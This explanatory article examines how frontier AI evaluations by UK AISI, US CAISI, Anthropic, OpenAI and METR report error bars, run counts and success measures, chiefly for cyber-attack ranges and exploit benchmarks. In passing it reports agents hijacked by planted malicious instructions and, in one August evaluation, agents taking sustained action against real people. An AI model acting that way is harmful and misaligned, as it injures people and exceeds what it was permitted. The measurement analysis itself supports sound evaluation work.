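# How published evaluations of frontier AI models report uncertainty, repeated runs and reliability

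## What an evaluation score is and why repeating the test can change it

An evaluation of an AI model tests it on a set of problems and reports how often it succeeded. Evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, cover skills such as programming, biology and breaking into computer systems. Results are usually published as a percentage or a count. For example, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

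Scores like these are measurements. Repeating the same test might well produce a different score, even if the model has not become better or worse.

### Who publishes scores, and who acts on them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has been building its testing team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).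 The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, abbreviated to CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published that November. Reports from before the order carry the older names. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's duties include assessing foreign models and running unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the US centre founded in November 2024. The network has members from nine countries and the European Union and works on shared methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced one product of that work,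 a list of practices for automated testing.

Developers such as OpenAI also publish scores for their own models, as do independent evaluators such as the security firm Irregular for the models they test. The AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to test for, and so have a legitimacy that developers lack. There is now some doubt about how far this holds for the US centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) described a request for centre officials to report informally to a White House office.

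Decisions depend on these scores. OpenAI, for example, sorts its models by risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower, at "High". OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical for the forthcoming Astra because the model performed so strongly in preliminary tests.

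In the United States, test results also determine which models the government asks to see early. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of cyber ability and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing power. Outsiders would find the arrangement hard to check because the test is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. The Federation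 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and rules on who meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

Scores also have less formal uses. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). NIST's news items include an agreement for the US centre to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. These uses rely heavily on a young science. In its early lessons, AISI judged that evaluations were not yet mature enough to certify a system as safe.

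### From prompt to score

To test whether a model can break into a computer, AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, each of which is one task. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to find it.

The model starts from a prompt, a text that describes the target and the goal. A language model only produces text, so the tester connects it to agent software, or "scaffolding" in AISI's vocabulary, which supplies tools, instructions and some handling of errors. The model writes a command, perhaps one that lists the services running on the target. The agent software executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which writes its next command. A hard task can take hundreds of such steps. The loop stops when the model submits an answer, or when it has used up its token budget, the limit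 on how much text it may process and produce. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

A grader then scores the model's answer. For a hidden flag, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with the flag and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Open-ended questions are harder to mark, so AISI gives those to human experts, or to a second language model with a marking scheme that experts wrote, after checking that model's marks against the experts' marks. A tester can also give partial credit for milestones, so that a model that gets most of the way to the flag scores higher than one that makes no progress.

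A run is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to grade. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. If a model solves one task in 6 of 10 runs and another in all 10, its success rate across the two tasks is 80%. Many reports call this pass@1 to distinguish it from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

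### Why the second score differs from the first

A score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection. A test with equal numbers of both would have produced a score of 76%, and one with nine network tasks for every evasion task would have produced 95%. Neither mixture is the correct one, and a tester who wrote new tasks to the same specification would still get easier or harder ones by chance.

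The model also behaves differently from run to run. It generates its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Testers can adjust the "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely tokens come up more or less often. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness but not always all of it, since rounding in the servers' arithmetic can depend on what else they are processing. In an agent task, small differences compound because one different command early on turns up different information, which affects the steps that follow.

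The effect can be large. AISI's range (a practice network) "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, with the same network and goal each time. A tester who had stopped after one run would have reported either a complete break-in or a failure.

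Equipment faults can also change a score. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra 12 runs at Zero Energy, and an infrastructure fault stopped the last of them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute therefore wrote "every completed run". The score is 11 out of 11, or 100%, if the broken run is left out, and 11 out of 12, or 92%, if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out seems right here because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but the choice is harder when a model's own actions crash the test machine.

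Finally, a score depends on the test conditions, which are everything the tester fixes apart from the task, including the agent software, the token budget, the prompts, the model version, how the servers run the model, and the model's safeguards. A larger token budget lets a model recover from a dead end, and better tools prevent some mistakes. Different versions of a model can also share a name. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. The newer version may be better at the task, but with only ten runs each, luck could also account for the gap.

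### Chance error and systematic error

Some of this variation is chance error, which averages out. Random sampling raises the score in some repetitions and lowers it in others, so the mean of many repetitions settles close to a fixed value. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so repeating the test does not reduce it.

On the Zero Energy range, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained. Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be due to luck alone, but they do not show how much the head start helped. More runs on the same set-up would not show that either, so the tester would have to correct the mistake and run the test again.

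Other systematic errors are harder to spot. A grader may reject correct answers in an unexpected format, or the questions may have appeared in the model's training data. AISI is also concerned that testers will underestimate what a model can do if they put too little effort into prompts and tools, and overestimate it if they tune the prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test. To avoid overestimating, AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

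Whether something counts as an error depends on the question. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which makes sense for measuring what the models are capable of. The same choice biases the result upwards as a measure of what a member of the public could do with the released product, and AISI warned readers about this. But Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US centre, that claims about a capability such as mathematical reasoning often go beyond what the benchmark measured, which was accuracy on a particular set of mathematics problems.

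### Putting a number on chance error

Take an invented test of 40 tasks with one run at each. A model solves 24 of them, so its score is 60%.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. Each result is 1 or 0 and the average is 0.6, so the 24 successes are 0.4 above it and the 16 failures are 0.6 below. Squaring those distances and adding them gives 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 9.6. Dividing by 39, one less than the number of tasks, gives 0.246. Subtracting one is a standard correction for having estimated the average from the same data. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.246, about 0.496.

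The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the average itself. It is smaller, because high and low results partly cancel. For independent results it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number:

0.496 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points.

An error bar extending one standard error either side of the score covers the true value about two times in three. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which here gives 60 plus or minus 15.4, or roughly 45 to 75. The 95% means that if many testers each drew 40 fresh tasks and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value. The method is only approximate for small samples, and it gives a standard error of zero for a result like 12 out of 12, so such cases need other kinds of interval.

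The "true value" here is the model's generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider set of tasks that the 40 represent. Some readers care only about benchmark accuracy, the success rate on exactly those 40, which is less uncertain. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 12 and solves each of the remaining 8 half the time. Only the results on those 8 can change when the tester repeats the test. The number of these it solves has a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.25), or 1.4 tasks, so the score typically moves by about 3.5 points. Averaging over more repetitions shrinks that variation towards zero. For generalized accuracy, even endless repetition would only reduce the standard error from 7.8 points to about 7, because the score would still depend on which 40 tasks were chosen.

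Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true success rate is above 50%. The interval from 45 to 75 includes 50, so the test doesn't show whether the model needs them. If the same 60% had come from 160 tasks, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the interval would be about 52 to 68, which is entirely above 50. Readers need the error bar, or the number of tasks and runs behind it, to distinguish the two results, and Keller and colleagues note that some presentations of benchmark results leave error bars out.

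## What government testers print beside their scores

Government testers have no common format for reporting uncertainty. Since late 2024, the British and American institutes have printed error bars of one standard error, 95% confidence intervals, bands from the worst run to the best, and percentages with no error estimate. Some scores have appeared without an error estimate in one publication and with one in a later publication.

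### The joint report on o1

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), both since renamed, described their tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1. They listed three sources of chance error: the model's random outputs, test environments that behave inconsistently, and the choice of tasks. Their error bars extend one standard error either side of the score. They calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across N tasks by √(N − 1).

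The American half of the cyber testing used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture the flag challenges, with ten runs at each. o1 solved 18 of the 40 at least once, so its pass@10 was 45%. The printed score is 45.0 ± 8.0, and the 8.0 matches one standard error across the 40 challenges. That is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 0.080, with 39 in place of 40 because the formula uses the sample standard deviation. Reading the ± 8.0 as a 95% interval would make the score look twice as precise as it is, since the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 61%.

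o1's success rate over all 400 runs was 34.5% ± 7.1. An error of 7 points may look large for 400 results, and if all 400 were independent it would be only 2.4. But the institute first averaged the ten runs at each task and then measured how widely the 40 averages scattered. They scattered a lot, because o1 failed every run at 22 of the tasks and succeeded every time at about a dozen. Runs at the same task tend to agree, so repeating them adds little about o1's ability on new challenges.

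The British institute chose 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported pass@10 at each level of difficulty. Both institutes preferred pass@10 for tasks where a user can easily check an answer and try again. Readers can use the task counts to catch mistakes. On the 13 challenges at "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, o1's pass@10 is 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. Six successes out of 13 make 46%, but no whole number of successes makes 36%. O1's score on vulnerability discovery alone is also 36%, so someone probably copied the figure from there.

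The success measure also changes with the subject. In biology, the American institute reported accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but for 33 questions about cloning it also scored the model's most frequent answer over 20 trials. In machine learning, it scored nine tasks on a scale from 0 (no improvement on the starting model) to 100 (the best human result), and reported both the average score and the best of ten runs. The British institute used the plain success rate for software engineering. o1's scores of 45% in cyber, 48% in machine learning and 50% in software engineering therefore each measure a different kind of success.

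The institutes warned that the error bars do not account for agent design. This mattered for o1 because the early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. Different fixes might have produced a different score, and the ± 8.0 does not include that uncertainty.

### Headlines and trend lines in 2025

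In September 2025 CAISI announced its comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The announcement gives percentages and ratios without error bars or run counts. For example, it reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

Ratios like this are hard to judge without the counts behind them. If attackers hijacked one model in 12 of 100 scenarios and another in 1 of 100, the ratio would be 12. One more success against the second model would cut it to 6.

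That December CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and six other models. It gave them to one decimal place, again without errors or run counts, and referred readers to its DeepSeek report for the method. Readers can infer some of the missing information from the decimals. One of the mathematics benchmarks, OTIS-AIME 2025, has 30 problems, so a single run at each could only produce multiples of about 3.3 points. Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 84.3% doesn't fit that pattern, but it matches 177 correct answers out of 210, which would be seven runs at each problem. Six of the seven models' scores on that benchmark fit a total of 210.

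The British institute, AISI, took a different approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* the same month. The report pooled two years of testing on more than 30 systems to describe the direction of progress, and AISI said it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. AISI repeated each task ten times for each model unless a caption gives another number. It included standard error bars "where applicable", without explaining when they apply. The text gives a confidence interval for one result, from a study of people writing laboratory protocols. Access to a frontier model multiplied the odds of a feasible protocol by 4.7, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI did not give the confidence level there, so readers have to assume the usual 95%.

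Many of its charts use step lines that follow the best model so far. These lines never fall, so they tend to overstate ability when scores are noisy. If five equally good models each take a noisy test, the best of their five scores will on average be higher than their true ability. This bias is probably minor compared with gains as large as those AISI reported, such as the rise from just over 10% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks in under two years. It matters more for small steps near the end of a line.

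### Mythos Preview and The Last Ones

By April 2026, AISI had reduced the number of runs on some of its short hacking tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs per task on the easier levels for models up to Claude 4 Opus, and five for GPT-5 and its successors. Every model has five runs per task on the harder levels. The text gives Mythos Preview's headline result, a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, without a margin of error.

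AISI then tested GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite had 95 tasks in four tiers. It says that on the expert tier, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The technology site The Decoder noted that the gap between the top two models is within the margin of error.

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 runs and Mythos Preview in 72, a difference of three runs between the two leading models.

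Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a cyber range such as The Last Ones requires many linked steps. The Last Ones simulates a network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range is easier than a real company's network in some respects, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

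AISI reports two measures for the range: the number of runs that finish and the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The average doesn't show how uneven the runs were. The three finished runs, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

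The Mythos Preview that later finished 6 of 10 runs was a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

### Why a minimum-to-maximum band is not a confidence interval

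AISI's charts for The Last Ones plot the average number of steps against the tokens used, with a shaded band around each line from the worst run to the best at that point. The band looks like the confidence intervals often shaded in scientific papers, but adding runs can only widen it or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval usually narrows.

A confidence interval for an average gets narrower as runs accumulate, but a band from minimum to maximum can only widen or stay the same, because it covers every run. If the results of individual runs follow a bell curve, the band from five runs is on average 2.3 standard deviations wide, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 2.5 standard deviations wide. With 15 runs, the band grows to 3.5 and the interval shrinks to 1.1.

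The band is also an unreliable guide to the next run. After n runs and one more, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest, so, ignoring ties, the new run falls outside the old band with probability 2/(n + 1). That is one time in three after five runs, and one in eight after 15.

This matters for the April chart because its run counts are unequal. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have ten runs up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. Their bands could narrow abruptly at 10 million tokens because ten runs stop there, and their averages could jump for the same reason. AISI drew a dashed line at that point and listed the counts in the caption, so a careful reader can allow for this. The band does show how far the most successful run got, which may be more useful than the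 average to someone worried about an attacker who can make several attempts.

### A time horizon with bootstrap bands

AISI's May publication also contains the most thorough treatment of chance error in any of these reports. It applies to the cyber time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. AISI estimated how long an expert would take on each task in its suite of short hacking challenges, timing experts on over a third of the tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. It then used a method from METR, a non-profit evaluator, to fit a curve for a model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen level.

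The *Trends Report* had used a success rate of 50%. In May AISI used 80%, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated that with this limit Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

AISI computed the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates repeating the whole test. It drew tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until it had as many as in the original. For each task drawn, it sampled from that task's actual runs in the same way. It then refitted the curve and recorded the new time horizon. AISI repeated this procedure 1,000 times. On the chart, an inner band covers the central 50% of the results and an outer band the central 95%. The bands reflect both the choice of tasks and the model's inconsistency between runs.

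A bootstrap only resamples the existing tasks, so it can't show how models would perform on longer ones, and the suite had become too easy. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. With almost no failures on the longest tasks, the data hardly constrain the task length at which the success curve falls, and AISI reported very large upper error bars for both models.

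The bands also leave out any error in the human times, which rest on few measurements for the six longest tasks. In February, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. It separately checked whether one unusual model explained the faster trend by leaving out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI did not claim to know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

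### CAISI's scores, first without errors and then with them

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The main table gives whole percentages for four models on nine benchmarks, without error margins or run counts. Only the bottom row, a capability score that combines the benchmarks, has a 95% confidence interval, which is 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Ten weeks later, the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated many of the same scores with error estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, became 43.8 ± 5.4. In May, the 44% had appeared beside 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, and readers could not tell that the error on the higher score was larger than the three-point gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on a set of hacking challenges still had no error estimate in July. CAISI had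 used a statistical model to estimate that score from a subset of the challenges, so it is presumably among the least certain in the table.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses several conventions for uncertainty. Error bars show one standard error on the individual benchmarks and 95% intervals on the aggregate charts. A chart of automated hijacking attacks shows the median and interquartile range of five runs. The captions for the charts of how often models complied with malicious requests do not mention error. The appendix does not define its ± values, but they match one standard error. It lists GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score.

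CAISI did not give run counts for these benchmarks, but readers can work some of them out from the errors. GLM-5.2's score of 39.3 ± 2.9 on the hacking set, CTF-Archive, fits 112 successes in 285 attempts. The set has 285 challenges, so CAISI probably ran each one once. On OTIS-AIME, the score of 98.6 ± 0.8 fits 207 correct out of 210, or seven runs at each of 30 problems. The other two mathematics sets have 55 and 58 problems, and most of their scores fit four runs at each. CAISI seems to have repeated short benchmarks until each had a little over 200 results.

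Some scores seem to cover fewer tasks than the scores beside them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 programming problems, the error is 2.0 for GLM-5.2 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The larger error is consistent with 184 successes in only 250 results.

The reconstruction also shows that CAISI had departed from the method in the 2024 o1 report, in which the American institute averaged the answers to each problem before calculating the error. An error of 0.8 on OTIS-AIME is correct if all 210 answers are independent. Averaging by problem first would also give 0.8 if the three wrong answers fell on three different problems, but 1.4 if they all fell on the same one.

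The effect is probably larger on ExploitBench, which asks models to build working attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Each flaw carries 16 flags for partial progress, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% ± 0.9 of the flags. The errors for all four models with a score are consistent with three runs at each flaw, if all 1,968 flag results are treated as independent. But flags for the same flaw are closely related, since a model that can run arbitrary code has usually earned many of the easier flags too. If CAISI did treat them as independent, the true standard error for performance on new flaws is probably well above 0.9 percentage points.

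### Kimi K3 and after

On 23 July, about two weeks after the date on the GLM-5.2 report, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of another Moonshot model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This time, the error bars on the ExploitBench chart are 95% confidence intervals, which makes them about twice as long as those on the earlier chart for equally precise scores.

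The Decoder gave GLM-5.2's new score as 24.4%, three points above its 21.4% in the earlier report. Two repetitions with a standard error of 0.9 points each would seldom differ by that much. Either the test conditions had changed or the standard error was underestimated. The institutes did not explain the difference.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Its aggregate capability score has a wider interval than other models' scores because, the institutes explain, it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the others draw on many more tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 runs and averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two results were 6 and 7 completions in 10 runs. The text gives no interval for any of these figures.

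AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that month, compares models whose parameters anyone can download with those that developers keep private. It keeps AISI's usual format, with five runs at each of 70 short tasks, ten runs on The Last Ones, and shading from minimum to maximum. Some lines on the range chart follow a model's best attempt instead of its average. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones, and only eight of the 70 are at expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI then tried the task again. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it means that the five attempts reported for a task leave out any that the model refused.

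AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, having reported in August that agents in one evaluation took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The Zero Energy results followed in December. AISI says the Zero Energy range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and that its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it. The headline result is only a count of completed runs.

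### The reports compared

"Fits" in the table marks a run count worked out from the printed scores and errors.

| Report | Date | Error shown | Runs per task | Success measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI on o1 | Dec 2024 | One standard error | 10 on Cybench; 20 trials for one biology measure | pass@1, pass@10, best of 10, accuracy |
| CAISI on DeepSeek (announcement) | Sep 2025 | None | Not stated | Percentages and ratios |
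| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | None | Not stated; fits 7 on OTIS-AIME | Success rate |
| AISI on trends | Dec 2025 | Standard error on some charts | 10 unless a caption differs | Success rate; 50% time horizon |
| AISI on Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Minimum to maximum on the range | 5 or 10 on short tasks; 5, 10 or 15 on the range | Success rate; steps and completions |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 95% interval, aggregate score only | Not stated | Success rate |
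| AISI on time horizons | May 2026 | Bootstrap bands of 50% and 95%; minimum to maximum on the range | 10 on the range; not stated for short tasks | 80% time horizon; steps and completions |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Jul 2026 | Standard error, 95% interval, middle half of runs or none, depending on the chart | Mostly not stated; fits 1 to 7 | Success rate; share of flags |
| AISI on open-weight models | Jul 2026 | Minimum to maximum on the range | 5 on short tasks; 10 on the range | Success rate; steps |
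| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 95% interval on ExploitBench and aggregate score | 10 on the range; not stated for ExploitBench | Share of flags; steps and completions |
| AI Security Institute on Zero Energy | Dec 2026 | Headline result is a count | 12, one of them cut short by a fault | Completions |

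## What AI developers and independent evaluators print

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a frontier model. The card describes how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it found. A developer has a greater stake in the results than a government tester does. It also sets its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests, and decides whether the scores require it to add safeguards. To check that decision, readers need to know how uncertain the scores are and what score would have changed it.

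### Anthropic's thresholds for biology and AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds, based partly on an exercise in which teams used the model on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions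 without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Printing "13 of 16" instead of 81% is good practice, because readers can work out the uncertainty. A 95% interval designed for small samples runs from about 57% to 93%. It should probably be wider, since people in the same team influence each other's answers. The 15 days are harder to interpret, because some of the increase could come from the particular teams and graders, and only the spread of the estimates would show how much. The feasibility figure is the best score any report achieved, so it will tend to rise as more teams take part, even if the models don't improve.

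But better error bars would not settle the decision without a cutoff to compare the scores with. Mowshowitz agrees that the model belongs below CB-2, but he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he calls these assessments "a function of vibes". Anthropic's approach has some merit, because its card describes persistent failures of judgment, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work, that a fixed cutoff on days saved would ignore. Still, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model came to the threshold.

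Anthropic expresses uncertainty about its conclusions in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the company's threshold judgments as somewhat uncertain and raises the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". This is more candid than giving only a verdict, but Anthropic doesn't state what range of risk "low" covers.

Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered Autonomy Threat Model 2, a threshold he connects with AI speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had published an estimate of that speed-up, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.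 The range is a judgment about mixed evidence rather than a confidence interval, and no formula connects its width to the amount of data.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to reveal the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what evidence is missing, which is unusual.

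METR also contributed to the card for Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. With 212 scores, chance errors in individual benchmarks largely cancel out, but any systematic error in how Anthropic ran the tests would remain.

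Anthropic is good at recording corrections. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company listed its changes in a public changelog. It had put the wrong model name on several figures and had given the effort level (a setting for how much work the model does before answering) for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result as "max" when it was "high". The second mistake matters because anyone who tried to reproduce the result would have used the wrong test conditions.

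Its launch posts follow a looser standard. The introduction to the 5.2 post reports that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One success proves that a task is possible, but the introduction does not mention how many other devices or problems the models attempted, so a reader can't calculate a success rate.

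### OpenAI's single figures and Google's two thresholds

OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as single figures: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. A reader can't put an error bar on the 98% without the number of problems behind it. CAISI, by contrast, printed an error estimate with GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score.

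Chance error is a minor issue for Astra's results on ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, but a table of OpenAI's cyber results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* has a second row for it, marked "June-August 2026", where Astra scored 39.0%. This version presumably uses more recent software flaws. If so, the 100% applies only to one fixed set of flaws, and the 39% is more relevant to someone worried about attacks on today's software. An error bar on the first score would not have revealed the 61-point drop, so OpenAI's decision to print both scores was more useful than an error bar would have been.

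OpenAI also gave two success measures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It gained only 13 points, which means it failed on much the same tasks every time. As noze points out, OpenAI also said that it measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards of the released product.

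While OpenAI still could not rule out that Astra met its Critical cyber threshold, it planned to restrict the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by the launch the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason for caution seems right, since a noisy test then leads to more safeguards. But OpenAI defines the threshold by what a model can do to "many well-protected systems", and no benchmark score corresponds to that, so outsiders can't calculate how far above the threshold Astra is.

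After the launch, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card. It added a note in the main text and reported the results from the new versions in an appendix, so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

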